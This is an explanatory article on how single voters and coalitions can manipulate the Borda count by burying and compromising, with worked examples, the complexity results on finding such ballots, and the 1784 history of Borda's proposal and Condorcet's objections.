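# How one voter can manipulate the Borda count, and why its defenders accepted the weakness

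## The Borda count and a ballot that changes the winner

The Borda count is a voting rule that chooses one winner from several candidates, whom each voter ranks from best to worst. With m candidates, a ballot gives m − 1 points to the candidate in first place, m − 2 to the second, and so on down to 0 for the last, and the candidate with the highest total wins. The rule is named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in France in 1770. OpaVote (2017), an online voting service, lists baseball's Most Valuable Player award, the Heisman Trophy and the Eurovision Song Contest as users of the Borda count, though each has its own scale of points. Unlike a plurality election, in which each voter names one candidate and the candidate with the most votes wins, the Borda count uses the whole ranking. A voter can exploit this by keeping her favourite on top and rearranging the candidates below to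 change the result.

Macmillan's *An Introduction to Manipulability*, a college textbook section, shows how one voter can manipulate the Borda count, using an example with two voters and four candidates. Voter 1 ranks the candidates ABCD, from best to worst, and voter 2 ranks them BCAD. The four places on a ballot are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 points. A gets 3 points from voter 1 and 1 from voter 2, for a total of 4. B gets 2 and 3, for a total of 5. C gets 1 and 2, for a total of 3, and D gets none. B, voter 1's second choice, wins by a point.

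She would rather have A. Her ballot already gives A the full 3 points, so the only way to help A is to lower B's total. Her first idea is to drop B to the bottom and leave the rest in order, giving ACDB. B falls to 3, below A's 4. But C moves up a place, which raises C's total from 3 to 4 and ties it with A's.

The attempt fails because every ballot awards 3 + 2 + 1 + 0 = 6 points, whatever the order, so the 2 points that B loses must go to other candidates. ACDB gives one of them to C, who was close enough to A for it to matter. D had no points and can receive both without coming near the lead. So voter 1 also swaps C and D, casting ADCB, and A wins alone.

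| Voter 1's ballot (voter 2 always casts BCAD) | A | B | C | D | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 4 | 5 | 3 | 0 | B wins |
| ACDB | 4 | 3 | 4 | 1 | A and C tie |
| ADCB | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 | A wins |

The scores in each row should add up to 12. A University of Wisconsin course page, *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, stops at ACDB and lists C's score as 3, which would make A the winner. But its four scores add up to only 11, because C's score should be 4, which ties A. ADCB is the only one of voter 1's 24 possible ballots that elects A outright. A needs 3 points from her to reach 4. B and C stay below 4 only if she gives B none and C at most 1, so D must get 2.

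### The terms, and what the score counts

A ballot here is one voter's ranking of all the candidates, without ties. Taylor's *Social Choice and the Mathematics of Manipulation* (2005) defines a profile as an ordered list of ballots, one for each of the n voters. Voter 1's sincere ballot, which states her true order of preference, is ABCD. A voter manipulates the election when she casts an insincere ballot that produces a winner she truly prefers to the one her sincere ballot would have produced.

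In *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting* (2016), Conitzer and Walsh use "manipulation" purely as a technical term and grant that strategic voting may not be manipulative in the everyday sense. They object to strategic voting for practical reasons. For instance, well-informed voters end up with more effective votes than the rest, and people put effort into working out how to vote that they could have put into something else.

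A candidate's Borda score is also the number of rivals ranked below that candidate, added up over all the ballots. Counting this way makes the manipulation easier to see. A has three candidates below it on voter 1's sincere ballot and only D below it on voter 2's, so A scores 3 + 1 = 4. With m candidates, the score of candidate x is the sum over all voters of m minus x's place on the ballot. As Taylor explains, this is also the total number of votes x would collect in one-to-one contests against every other candidate. On the sincere ballots, B collects 1 vote against A, 2 against C and 2 against D, for a score of 5.

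Seen this way, ADCB contains three false statements: that voter 1 prefers C to B, D to B, and D to C. The first two turn B's 2–0 victories over C and D into 1–1 draws, so B's total drops from 5 to 3. C gains a vote against B and loses one against D, so C stays at 3. A's contests don't change. A ballot doesn't show whether a preference for D over B is real or invented, so the rule counts either one in full.

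Voting theorists call what voter 1 did to B burying, which means ranking a strong rival lower than one sincerely would. Compromising means ranking an acceptable candidate higher than one sincerely would, to stop a worse one. Green-Armytage (2013), in *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, credits both terms to Blake Cretney's website about voting methods and illustrates them with an electorate of 100 voters. Of these, 49 rank three candidates ABC, 24 rank them BAC, 24 rank them BCA, and 3 rank them CBA. In a plurality election, A wins with 49 votes to B's 48, but if C's three supporters compromise and vote for B, B wins with 51. Under the Borda count, B wins by 148 points to A's 122 if everyone votes sincerely. Voter 1 acted alone, but burying B here takes a large bloc acting together. If the 49 ABC voters cast ACB instead, B falls to 99 points and A wins.

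In the 2005 glossary *Voting methods*, Green-Armytage notes that burying a rival often improves the chances of a candidate the voter likes even less, and that compromising often damages the voter's own favourite.

### What voter 1 had to know

Macmillan assumes that voter 1 knew which ballot voter 2 would cast. Voter 1 needed to know the full order because, ties aside, BCAD is the only one of voter 2's 24 possible ballots against which ADCB turns a defeat for A into a victory.

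Voter 1's insincere ballot, ADCB, backfires against some of the other ballots voter 2 could have cast. Suppose voter 2 had cast DBCA. If voter 1 votes sincerely, the scores are A 3, B 4, C 2 and D 3, and B wins as before. If she casts ADCB, the scores are A 3, B 2, C 2 and D 5, and she elects the candidate she likes least. Giving D two points was harmless in the original example only because voter 2 had ranked D last. B wins on sincere ballots in both cases, so a reliable forecast that B was about to win would not have been enough to protect her.

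In *It's Not All Black and White*, Hartman, Segal-Halevi and Tao (2025) point out that the usual definition of manipulation counts a false ballot as profitable if it helps the voter for some combination of the other ballots. This in effect assumes that she knows how everyone else will vote or is willing to act as if she did. They contrast this with a safe manipulation, which sometimes helps the voter and never harms her, whatever the ballots unknown to her turn out to be. If voter 1 knows nothing about voter 2's ballot, voting ADCB is not safe.

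Manipulation may still be a practical worry. Berzi, Bubboloni and Gori (2025), in *Manipulation of positional social choice correspondences under incomplete information*, agree that in many settings nobody could know the other ballots in such detail. But they stress that a voter may sometimes need much less information, and that the weakness becomes more serious the less information a voter needs and the easier it is to get. How much a voter needs depends on the rule and on the numbers of voters and candidates, so the two-voter example cannot show what is needed in larger elections.

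### When burying is not enough

In Macmillan's second example, voter 1 again ranks the candidates ABCD, but voter 2 now ranks them CDBA. The scores are A 3, B 3, C 4 and D 2, so C wins. Voter 1 would rather see A or B elected.

She cannot elect A, because her ballot already gives A the maximum 3 points and voter 2 gives A none. C gets only 1 point from her, so she can lower C's total only to 3. If she buries C and changes nothing else, casting ABDC, all four candidates tie at 3 points.

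Voter 1 can make B win, but only if she both compromises and buries. Moving B to the top gives BACD, which raises B's score to 4 and ties it with C. Moving C to the bottom as well gives BADC, and B wins with 4 points to 3 for C, 3 for D and 2 for A. This ballot ranks her real favourite, A, second and takes a point from it, but that does her no harm here because A could not have won anyway. BADC is again the only ballot that makes B win.

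Neither result depends on having just two voters. A study guide to the textbook chapter, also titled *The Manipulability of Voting Systems*, gives an example with five voters, whose ballots are BADC, ABCD, ABDC, BACD and DCAB. A wins with 11 points to B's 10. The first voter, whose favourite is B, then replaces BADC with BCDA. A falls to 9, B stays on 10, and B wins. Simply burying A is enough here because C and D, on 4 and 5 points, are too far behind to win with the 2 points taken from A.

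Compromising can also work by itself, as it does in a family of four-candidate elections that Berker, Conitzer and colleagues (2026) build in *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?*. In the version with 13 voters, one voter's sincere ballot is ABCD, one other voter casts DABC, three cast BCDA, three cast CDAB and five cast DCBA. The totals are A 8, B 17, C 26 and D 27. D is the first voter's last choice, and she can't bury D because it is already at the bottom of her ballot. So she moves C, her third choice, to the top and casts CABD. This raises C's total by 2, and C beats D by 28 to 27, which gives her her third choice instead of her last.

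### The textbook definition

Macmillan calls a voting system manipulable if somebody can produce two elections and one voter that meet three conditions:

- neither election ends in a tie;
- that voter's ballot is the only one that changes;
- the voter prefers the second result to the first, taking her ballot in the first election as her true order of preference.

The first example shows the reason for the condition about ties. ACDB replaced a certain victory for B with a tie between A and C. Whether voter 1 should welcome that depends on how the tie is broken and on how much she minds C. Her ranking shows that she prefers A to B and B to C, but not whether she prefers an even chance of A or C to the certainty of B. If the election breaks ties alphabetically, A wins and ACDB is a successful manipulation. Berzi and colleagues instead keep ties and use a demanding test, under which a voter prefers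 one set of winners to a different one only if she likes every member of the first at least as much as every member of the second. By that test, voter 1 cannot rank the tie between A and C against B.

Limiting the change to one ballot includes voter 1's case but excludes that of the 49 voters who buried B together. The last condition excludes changes that only make the result worse for the voter. In the first example, voter 2 could also have changed the winner by moving B to the bottom, but B was voter 2's favourite and was already winning.

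A voting rule is strategy-proof only if no voter can ever gain by casting an insincere ballot, so one successful manipulation is enough to show that a rule is not. The instructor's manual for the chapter *The Manipulability of Voting Systems* warns teachers that students who fail to manipulate a particular set of ballots may decide that the rule itself is immune. The two-voter examples show that the Borda count is not strategy-proof, but this standard doesn't measure how often a chance to manipulate arises, how likely a voter is to notice it, or how much harm follows if she takes it.

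Both sides of the long dispute over the Borda count accept this arithmetic but disagree about how heavily it should weigh against the rule. OpaVote repeats Borda's reply that he intended the scheme only for honest men. Later defenders have argued that no reasonable rule escapes the problem, and that one voter seldom succeeds or does little harm. Most recently, they have cited work by Berker and colleagues to argue that a false ballot is worth only a few honest ones.

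## How many points one voter can move, and how to find the ballot that works

In the opening examples, voter 1 found her ballot by trying one order after another. The most she can gain from any order depends only on the number of candidates and the positions of two of them in her true ranking.

### The swing

Suppose a voter wants to replace the current winner, w, with a candidate x whom she likes better. She truly ranks x in place p and w in place q, with p smaller than q. Her sincere ballot gives m − p points to x and m − q to w, so it puts x ahead of w by q − p. If she ranks x first and w last, her ballot puts x ahead by m − 1, and no ballot can do better. Her swing is the difference between these two leads:

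swing = (m − 1) − (q − p) = (p − 1) + (m − q)

In the second form, p − 1 is the number of points she can add to x by compromising, and m − q is the number she can take from w by burying.

In Macmillan's first example, voter 1 ranked A first and B second, so her swing for A against B was 0 + 2 = 2. A trailed B by one point, and the ballot ADCB put A ahead by one. In the second example, C was winning, and she ranked B second and C third. Her swing for B against C was 1 + 1 = 2, which turned B's one-point deficit into a one-point lead. Her swing for her favourite, A, against C was only 0 + 1 = 1, which was too small.

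Since the voter truly ranks x above w, q − p is at least 1 and the swing is at most m − 2. The swing reaches m − 2 when x is immediately above w, even if she hardly cares which of them wins. It shrinks as the gap between them widens, and falls to 0 when x is first and w is last, because her sincere ballot already gives x the maximum score and w no points.

A large enough swing doesn't guarantee that x wins. The formula compares only x and w, and moving w down the ballot gives points to other candidates. One of them may overtake both, as C nearly did when voter 1 tried ACDB.

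### Why one voter cannot do it with three candidates

Borda scores are whole numbers, so an outright winner leads every rival by at least one point. To make x the outright winner instead, a voter has to turn x's deficit of at least one point into a lead of at least one, which takes a swing of at least 2. With three candidates, a voter can produce a swing of at most 3 − 2 = 1, so no single voter can replace one outright winner with another she prefers, however many people vote.

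The University of Wisconsin course page *The Manipulability of Voting Systems* proves the same theorem case by case. A voter called Bob wants A to win, but B is winning. His true order must be ABC, CAB or ACB. If it is ABC, casting ACB takes one point from B. If it is CAB, casting ACB adds one point to A. If it is ACB, his ballot already gives A the most points and B the fewest. He can at best create a tie between A and B.

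Two voters with the same ranking can exceed this limit, because their swings add up. Suppose two voters rank the candidates ABC, a third ranks them BCA and a fourth BAC. B wins with 6 points to A's 5 and C's 1. If one of the ABC voters casts ACB, A and B tie at 5. If both do, A wins with 5 points to B's 4 and C's 3.

### Four candidates or more

With four candidates, the swing can reach 2 points, which is just enough to put x ahead of w. For this to work, the voter must truly rank x immediately above w, and x must trail w by exactly one point. Both of Macmillan's examples meet these conditions, and so does the 13-voter election from Berker and colleagues. With m candidates, the voter can overturn a lead of up to m − 3 points outright, which is 1 point with four candidates and 7 with ten.

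The Wisconsin page shows how to build larger examples from the two-voter one. Any new candidates first go at the bottom of every ballot, which raises A, B, C and D by the same amount and leaves the new candidates behind them. New voters then come in pairs with opposite rankings, such as ABCDE and EDCBA. Each pair gives every candidate m − 1 points, so the differences between candidates stay the same.

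The page is wrong to add that the number of voters must be even. The instructor's manual for *The Manipulability of Voting Systems* has an example with three voters, one ranking the candidates ABCD and two ranking them BACD. B beats A by 8 points to 7, with C on 3 and D on 0. If the first voter casts ACDB instead, A beats B by 7 points to 6. Adding pairs of opposite ballots gives examples for every larger odd number of voters. The manual extends the idea as far as nine voters and six candidates, where changing one ballot turns B's 31–30 win into a 30–29 win for A.

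So for any number of candidates from four up, and any number of voters from two up, there is an election that one voter can manipulate. (A lone voter has no reason to, since her favourite wins anyway.)

### How ties reopen the door

The three-candidate theorem depends on the textbook's condition that neither election ends in a tie. Suppose voter 1 ranks the candidates ABC and voter 2 ranks them BCA. A has 2 points, B has 3 and C has 1, so B wins. If voter 1 casts ACB instead, all three candidates have 2 points. An alphabetical tie-break then elects A, voter 1's favourite, so a swing of 1 is enough to change the winner.

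If the election settles ties by drawing lots, casting ACB replaces a certain win for B with a one-in-three chance for each candidate. In *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024) assign each candidate a number for how much the voter values them, and value a draw at the average of those numbers. Suppose voter 1 values A at 1, B at b and C at 0. The draw is then worth (1 + b)/3, which is more than b only if b is below one half, so she should cast ACB if B is closer in value to C than to A.

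A swing of 1 can also succeed when the sincere ballots produce a tie. Suppose voter 2's true order is BAC rather than BCA. If both vote sincerely, A and B tie at 3 points and A wins alphabetically. Voter 2 can then bury A by casting BCA, and B wins outright by 3 points to 2. If voter 1 expects this, she can cast ACB, and A wins again through the three-way tie.

### A procedure that finds the ballot

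Four candidates allow 24 different ballots, but ten allow more than 3.6 million. A voter who knows how everyone else will vote doesn't have to search through them. Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, describe a procedure that fills in her ballot from the top. For the Borda count it can run as follows:

1. Add up the points that each candidate gets from the other ballots.
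2. Put x first, which fixes x's final total.
3. Give the next place to whichever remaining candidate is weakest on the other ballots, and continue in this way down to the last place.
4. If that candidate would overtake x, stop, because no ballot can make x win.

Bartholdi and colleagues count a tie as a victory for x and let the voter fill the next place with any candidate who would not overtake x. Choosing the weakest each time keeps the highest rival total as low as possible. If she wants x to win outright, she should also stop when a rival would tie with x.

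In the first opening example, voter 2's ballot gives B 3 points, C 2, A 1 and D 0. Voter 1 wants A to win, and the procedure gives her this ballot:

| Place | Candidate | Points from voter 2 | Points from voter 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | D | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | C | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 4 | B | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The resulting ballot is ADCB, and A wins outright. The looser version from Bartholdi and colleagues could have produced ACDB instead, because putting C second would only have tied C with A.

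A voter can run the procedure for each candidate she prefers to the current winner, starting with her favourite. In the second opening example, the procedure fails for A, because even the weakest rival, B, would tie with A if ranked second. It then succeeds for B and produces the ballot BADC.

The procedure never misses a manipulation. Suppose it stops with k places left to fill because each of the k remaining candidates would overtake x in the next place. On any other ballot, those k candidates can't all fit into the bottom k − 1 places, so at least one of them, y, stands in that next place or higher. There y gets at least as many points as the next place is worth, while x gets no more than the m − 1 points it already has. So y overtakes x on that ballot too, and no ballot can elect x.

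The voter only needs to know the total that each candidate gets from the other ballots, not how each ballot ranks the candidates. In the two-voter examples, the voter can work out voter 2's whole order from those totals. In a larger election, many different sets of ballots produce the same totals, and the same insincere ballot works against all of them.

### Whether difficulty protects the rule

Theorems show that every reasonable voting rule is open to manipulation. Bartholdi and colleagues looked for a rule that might still be safe in practice, because even a voter with perfect information would need too long to find the right ballot. They found one in a version of Copeland's method, which scores candidates by the one-to-one contests they win minus those they lose. This version, which chess federations use in some form, breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each candidate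 has beaten. Putting a favourite first can then accidentally help a rival, so the voter can't find the right ballot by filling it one place at a time.

Computational difficulty does not protect the Borda count from manipulation. With m candidates, the procedure for finding a ballot that works takes at most m steps, with at most m checks at each, so a computer finishes almost instantly even with hundreds of candidates.

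Holliday and colleagues tested whether a voter needs full information to find a ballot that works. They trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate eight voting rules in elections with 5 to 21 voters and 3 to 6 candidates. Each network received the voter's own preferences and one of six kinds of partial information, such as the number of first places each candidate had or the majority margin between each pair. They measured how difficult a rule is to manipulate by the size of network needed. The Borda count proved highly manipulable with limited information. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first places, did not, even though a voter with full information could gain quite a lot by manipulating it. Part of the reason may be that a voter who knows the pairwise margins can work out the differences between Borda scores, which is enough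 to run the procedure exactly.

### Two voters acting together

The calculation becomes harder when two allies have to coordinate their ballots. In an example from *Complexity of and Algorithms for the Manipulation of Borda, Nanson’s and Baldwin’s Voting Rules* (Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues, 2014), two other voters rank four candidates DBCA and CDBA, which gives A 0 points, B 3, C 4 and D 5. The allies want A to win, and the election breaks ties in their favour. If the first ally follows the one-voter procedure as far as she can, she casts ABCD, which brings A to 3 and each rival to 5. The second ally can then bring A only to 6, and whichever rival she puts second reaches 7. But if the allies plan together and cast ACBD and ABDC, all four candidates finish on 6 and A wins the tie-break.

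For years, nobody knew whether a fast method could always find such a pair of ballots. Researchers had settled the question for almost every other prominent rule, and Xia, Conitzer and Procaccia called Borda "the glaring exception". In 2011, *Complexity of and Algorithms for Borda Manipulation* proved that the problem is NP-hard for two allies. Betzler, Niedermeier and Woeginger independently proved the same thing that year.

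NP is a class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a polynomial-time method for solving it would give one for all of them, but nobody has found such a method.

The proof uses a number puzzle. Given q whole numbers that add up to q(q + 1), are there two orderings of the numbers 1 to q that add up to them, position by position? For 3, 4 and 5, the orderings 1, 3, 2 and 2, 1, 3 work. The allies in the example solved this puzzle. If last place counts as 1 point rather than 0, the first ally gave D, C and B 1, 3 and 2 points, and the second gave them 2, 1 and 3. Any other totals would have let a rival pass A. Davies and colleagues show how to turn every such puzzle into a Borda election in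 which the allies have no points to spare. A fast method for finding the allies' ballots would therefore also solve the puzzle quickly, and the puzzle is NP-hard.

The allies' problem is easy when there are two of them and only two other voters. Shen, Tang and Deng (2020), in *New Complexity Results on Coalitional Manipulation of Borda*, show that the allies can then always bring their candidate, x, at least level with the leaders. Each ally takes one opponent's ballot, reverses it and moves x to the top. A ballot and its reverse together give every candidate m − 1 points, so all the candidates would be tied before x moves up, and the move can only help x. In the example, reversing DBCA and CDBA gives exactly ACBD and ABDC. The problem becomes NP-hard with three other voters, or with two if one's vote counts for more than the other's.

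NP-hardness describes how the work grows in the worst cases, and for two allies with equal votes the work grows with the number of candidates. With five candidates, two allies who both put x first have only 24 × 24 = 576 pairs of ballots to try. For larger elections, Yang and Guo (2013), in *Exact Algorithms for Weighted and Unweighted Borda Manipulation Problems*, give a method whose running time grows roughly eightfold with each extra candidate. They also give polynomial-time methods for two allies when preferences are single-peaked, meaning that the candidates lie along a line and, on each side of her favourite, a voter likes candidates less the further away they are. When votes carry different weights, a coalition's problem can be NP-hard with just three candidates.

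### How often shortcuts succeed

Davies and colleagues tested shortcuts on the broader task of finding the smallest coalition that could elect a chosen candidate. Their elections had 4 to 128 candidates. In one set, every ranking was equally likely on each ballot. In the other, each ballot drawn made identical ballots more likely, so that many voters agreed.

The simplest shortcut, Reverse, adds one ally at a time and has each rank the rivals from weakest to strongest. It uses at most one more ally than necessary. Largest Fit plans all the allies' ballots together, giving the largest remaining score to the rival with the most room below x. Average Fit divides each rival's room by the number of scores the rival has yet to receive, and gives a score first to the rival with the highest average. Neither of these two methods has to build complete ballots as it goes, because Davies and colleagues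 prove that if the scores fit overall, the allies can always rearrange them into proper rankings.

| Shortcut | Smallest coalition found, independent ballots (32,502 elections) | Smallest coalition found, similar ballots (31,529 elections) |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 74.9% | 76.3% |
| Largest Fit | 83.0% | 41.7% |
| Average Fit | 98.7% | 99.7% |

These percentages leave out 178 elections for which an exact solver could not find the smallest coalition within an hour. Even if Average Fit had failed in all of them, its success rate would have been about 98% or higher in both sets. Before anyone had proved the problem NP-hard, Davies, Katsirelos and colleagues (2010) reported in *An Empirical Study of Borda Manipulation* that they had found the best manipulation in 99% of more than 60,000 random elections.

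Finding enough allies looks harder than calculating the ballots. The smallest coalitions averaged roughly 6 to 9 voters when ballots were independent, depending on the number of candidates, and 33 to 42 when they were similar. The members would all have to agree on a candidate and cast the ballots assigned to them, and the tests assume they know everyone else's scores.

A large group may not need to assign its members different ballots. *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?* (2026) analyses a large electorate in which a share θ of the voters rank the candidates 1, 2, 3 and so on down to m, while the rest are spread evenly over all possible orders. Candidate 1 wins if everyone votes sincerely. If everyone who prefers candidate 2 to candidate 1 instead casts the same ballot, with 2 first, m second and 1 last, candidate 2 wins as long as θ is below (m − 2)/(m +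 1). That threshold is 1/4 with three candidates, 2/5 with four and 8/11 with ten. With ten candidates and θ at 70%, the group is only 15% of the electorate but can defeat a candidate whom more than 70% of voters truly rank first. The strategy needs no difficult calculation, but it requires every member to take part and the other side not to respond.

### Adding elimination rounds

Two variants of the Borda count are harder to manipulate. Nanson's rule removes every candidate with a below-average Borda score, recounts the ballots among those who remain, and repeats until one is left. Baldwin's rule removes only the lowest scorer each time. Both elect the Condorcet winner, the candidate who beats every other in one-to-one majority comparisons, whenever there is one. The University of Melbourne used elections of this kind from 1926 to 1982, and the University of Adelaide adopted them in 1968.

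Davies and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard under either variant, even for a single voter. The one-voter procedure no longer works, because each elimination changes the remaining candidates' scores. Where the voter ranks one candidate can decide who is eliminated first, and so whether a different candidate later overtakes x. In the elections built for the proof, x can win only if the voter gets exactly the right group of candidates eliminated early, and finding that group is NP-hard.

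The shortcuts also did worse under Nanson's and Baldwin's rules. In tests with five candidates, five other voters and independent ballots, Average Fit found the smallest coalition in 99.8% of elections under the Borda count, 78.0% under Nanson's rule and 75.8% under Baldwin's. Elections of this size are still no safer under these rules than under the Borda count from a single voter with a computer and full information, because she can try all 120 possible ballots.

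## 1770 to 1784: Borda's proposal to the Academy of Sciences

Jean-Charles de Borda, a mathematician and naval officer, proposed his rule as a remedy for a flaw in plurality elections. The French Academy of Sciences, to which he belonged, printed his memoir, *On elections by ballot*, in 1784. Borda begins with the common belief that the candidate with the most votes is the one the electors prefer. He accepts this for two candidates but shows that it can fail with three.

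In Borda's example, 21 electors choose among A, B and C. Eight like A best. The other thirteen prefer both B and C to A, but seven of them vote for B and six for C. A wins with 8 votes to 7 and 6, although either rival would beat A 13 to 8 head-to-head. Borda compares B and C to two athletes who exhaust themselves against each other and then lose to a third weaker than both.

Borda blames the ballot, because an elector who names only B doesn't show whether A or C comes second, and Borda thinks this should count. He therefore asks each elector to rank all the candidates, a method he calls election by order of merit. He supposes that one of the 21 electors ranks the candidates ABC, seven rank them ACB, seven BCA and six CBA. He gives 3 points for a first place, 2 for a second and 1 for a third.

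| Candidate | First places | Second places | Third places | Points | Votes in one-to-one contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 13 | 37 | 8 + 8 = 16 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 7 | 42 | 13 + 8 = 21 |
| C | 6 | 14 | 1 | 47 | 13 + 13 = 26 |

C wins and A comes last, the reverse of the plurality result. Borda's scale gives every candidate one point more per ballot than the scale of 2, 1 and 0, so the differences between candidates are the same on both scales.

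### Why the steps count equally

Borda had to explain why the difference in value between first and second place should equal the difference between second and third. If an elector ranks the candidates ABC, B's merit could lie anywhere between A's and C's. Borda argues that nobody has any reason to say the elector meant to put B nearer to one than to the other, so he counts the two steps as equal. Because all electors are equal, he adds, a given place must also be worth the same on every ballot. If last place is worth a and each step is worth b, the places are worth a, a + b, a + 2b and so on. The choice of a and b doesn't affect the order of the candidates, so he sets both to 1.

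The first part of this argument is weak. De Grazia (1953), in *Mathematical Derivation of an Election System*, objects that the lack of a reason to put B nearer to A than to C does not justify putting B halfway between them. Laplace later derived the same point values from probability theory. The argument also assumes that ballots are sincere, because it starts from what a ranking reveals about an elector's opinion.

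Borda then proves that the points agree with the one-to-one votes. Suppose a candidate has y first places, x second places and z third places from E electors. The candidate's points come to 3y + 2x + z, which equals 2y + x + E because z = E − y − x. In one-to-one contests against the two rivals, the candidate gets two votes for each first place, one for each second place and none for each third place, for a total of 2y + x. So every candidate's points exceed their one-to-one votes by E, which is 21 in the example.

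This gave Borda a second way to hold the election, with a separate vote on each pair of candidates. He thought it too slow when there were many candidates, and ten candidates would need 45 votes. Barnett (2021), in *The French Connection*, suggests Borda may have described it to win over sceptics, since nobody disputes the result of a vote between two candidates. De Grazia doubts that the two methods would agree in practice, because a series of votes gives electors time to make deals. Borda's proof assumes that each elector votes on every pair according to one fixed ranking.

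### A ballot as a judgement of merit

Throughout his memoir, Borda describes electors as ranking the candidates by the merit they see in each. He never considers an elector who submits a ranking he doesn't believe, and the memoir does not contain his famous remark about honest men.

De Grazia suggests that Borda may not have known that voters often desert a favourite who seems certain to lose, but the mathematician the marquis de Condorcet did. He was the Academy's permanent secretary and wrote the summaries of the papers it published, according to Brian (2008), in *Condorcet and Borda in 1784. Misfits and Documents*. In his summary of Borda's memoir, Condorcet also discusses elections in which the electors vote repeatedly until one candidate has more than half or two-thirds of the votes. He explains that some electors must end by choosing the worthiest of those they think can win, rather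 than the worthiest of all. He counts this against repeated ballots because they then produce a man whom most electors think "not unworthy" rather than the best. He does not consider whether electors might also adjust a ranking to suit the candidates' chances.

The assumption of sincerity suited the Academy's elections. Members usually voted on candidates for a vacant place and sent the King a ranked list, which he could ignore but, as Barnett notes, generally followed. Borda's method produces such a list directly. The electors were also scientists assessing other scientists, so it made sense to ask them who had more merit as well as whom they wanted. This view of elections was also common outside the Academy. The historian Patrice Gueniffey writes that people in the French Revolution's elections regarded a vote as a judgement on men.

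But the Academy's members were not necessarily disinterested. Urken reports in *Grokking Condorcet's 1785 Essai* that lobbying was common in the Academy's elections, but members presented their favourites as "meritorious choices" and avoided debating the process openly. A ballot headed "order of merit" would have suited this language without changing anyone's motives. When the chemist Lavoisier led a reform of the Academy in 1785, his plan included Borda's method. Urken conjectures that members voting in secret could have colluded to protect their own advancement by ranking recently promoted colleagues low.

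Urken also thinks Borda's method would have made plots harder than plurality did, because the plotters would have needed to know how individual members ranked everyone. He probably overstates the protection, since a good estimate of the candidates' totals would have been enough.

### Burying the winner in Borda's example

In Borda's own example of 21 ballots, C beats the runner-up, B, by 5 points. Changing one ballot can shift the difference between two of the three candidates by at most 4 points, so no single voter can change the winner. A voter who truly prefers B to C can reduce C's lead by only 1 point by voting insincerely.

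The seven BCA voters have the most obvious reason to act together, since C is only their second choice. Each one who buries C by voting BAC takes a point from C but must give it to A. If k of them do this, C has 47 − k points, A has 37 + k, and B stays at 42.

| BCA voters who cast BAC | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 42 | 47 | C wins |
| 4 | 41 | 42 | 43 | C wins |
| 5 | 42 | 42 | 42 | Three-way tie |
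| 6 | 43 | 42 | 41 | A wins |
| 7 | 44 | 42 | 40 | A wins |

B's supporters cannot elect B outright by ranking C last, however many of them do it. It takes six to push C below B, and by then A, whom they all like least, has overtaken both. With no hopeless fourth candidate to rank second, they have to give A the points they take from C.

They could succeed with help from the one ABC voter, who also prefers B to C. If that voter compromises by casting BAC, B rises to 43 points and A drops by one. B then wins if exactly five or six of the seven BCA voters bury C, so the plan needs at least six people from two camps. If only four bury C, B ties with C, and if all seven do, B ties with A.

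A's other supporters, the seven ACB voters, already give A full points, so voting insincerely can only hurt them. If three of them bury C by casting ABC, then B, their last choice, beats C by 45 points to 44.

Plurality is easier to manipulate in this example. A beats B by 8 votes to 7, so two of C's six supporters can switch to B, their second choice, and elect B by 9 votes to 8. B still wins if more of them switch.

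At the end of the memoir, Borda asks how many first places a plurality winner needs to be certain of winning by his method too. He takes the worst case, in which everyone who doesn't rank the winner first ranks him last and puts the same rival first, while the winner's own supporters all put that rival second. With m candidates, the winner is safe only with more than (m − 1)/m of the first places, which is more than two-thirds with three candidates and more than three-quarters with four. If there are at least as many candidates as electors, he is safe only if the vote is unanimous. Borda remarks that this might justify the way a northern nation elects its king, and the Academy's summary identifies the nation as Poland.

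Borda was asking about sincere opinions, but the ballots in his worst case are the ones a united opposition would cast to bury the leader. His formula therefore also gives the number of first places a candidate needs to be safe from any insincere ballots by opposing voters. With 21 electors and three candidates, that number is 15, and C had six.

### The dates of the memoir

The usual date of 1770 for Borda's proposal comes from a footnote in the memoir, which says that he had presented its ideas to the Academy on 16 June of that year. Brian reports that no historian has found the earlier paper or any trace of it in the archives. He still thinks Borda probably discussed the subject then, because the Academy was debating its own reform at the end of the 1760s.

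The documented story begins on 14 July 1784, when Condorcet told the Academy that he planned to publish a book applying mathematics to majority decisions and asked for two referees. The book runs to almost 500 pages, but the referees read their report to the Academy three days later, and Brian suspects that Condorcet wrote the report himself. On 21 July, Borda read a memoir on elections, apparently to claim priority.

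Condorcet was in charge of the Academy's publications and did not want anything to delay his book. According to Brian, Condorcet got Borda's memoir into the volume then in press, although the Academy had settled its contents in April. The Academy published its volumes about three years late, so a paper that Borda dated to 1770 and read in 1784 appeared in the proceedings for 1781.

Urken accepts that Borda presented a paper in 1770 and suggests that Condorcet, who thought little of Borda's science, may have held it back for fourteen years. The two men belonged to opposing scientific and political camps, but Condorcet held no office in the Academy until 1773, and without any trace of the paper there is little evidence for the suspicion.

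Borda's observations were new to the Academy, and Condorcet called them "absolutely new" in his summary, but voting theory was older. Barnett, following the political scientist Iain McLean, traces its first discovery to Ramon Lull and Nicholas of Cusa, two medieval thinkers who wrote about elections in the Church.

### Condorcet's objections

Condorcet's book, the *Essai* of 1785, includes a short criticism of a method proposed by "a celebrated Geometer", who is plainly Borda. As Barnett translates it, Condorcet grants that the method is very simple and can avoid many of the faults of plurality, depending on the points chosen for each place. His objection is that it can still produce a winner whom the majority opposes. He gives an example with 81 voters:

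| Ballot | Voters |
|---|---|
| ABC | 30 |
| ACB | 1 |
| BAC | 29 |
| BCA | 10 |
| CAB | 10 |
| CBA | 1 |

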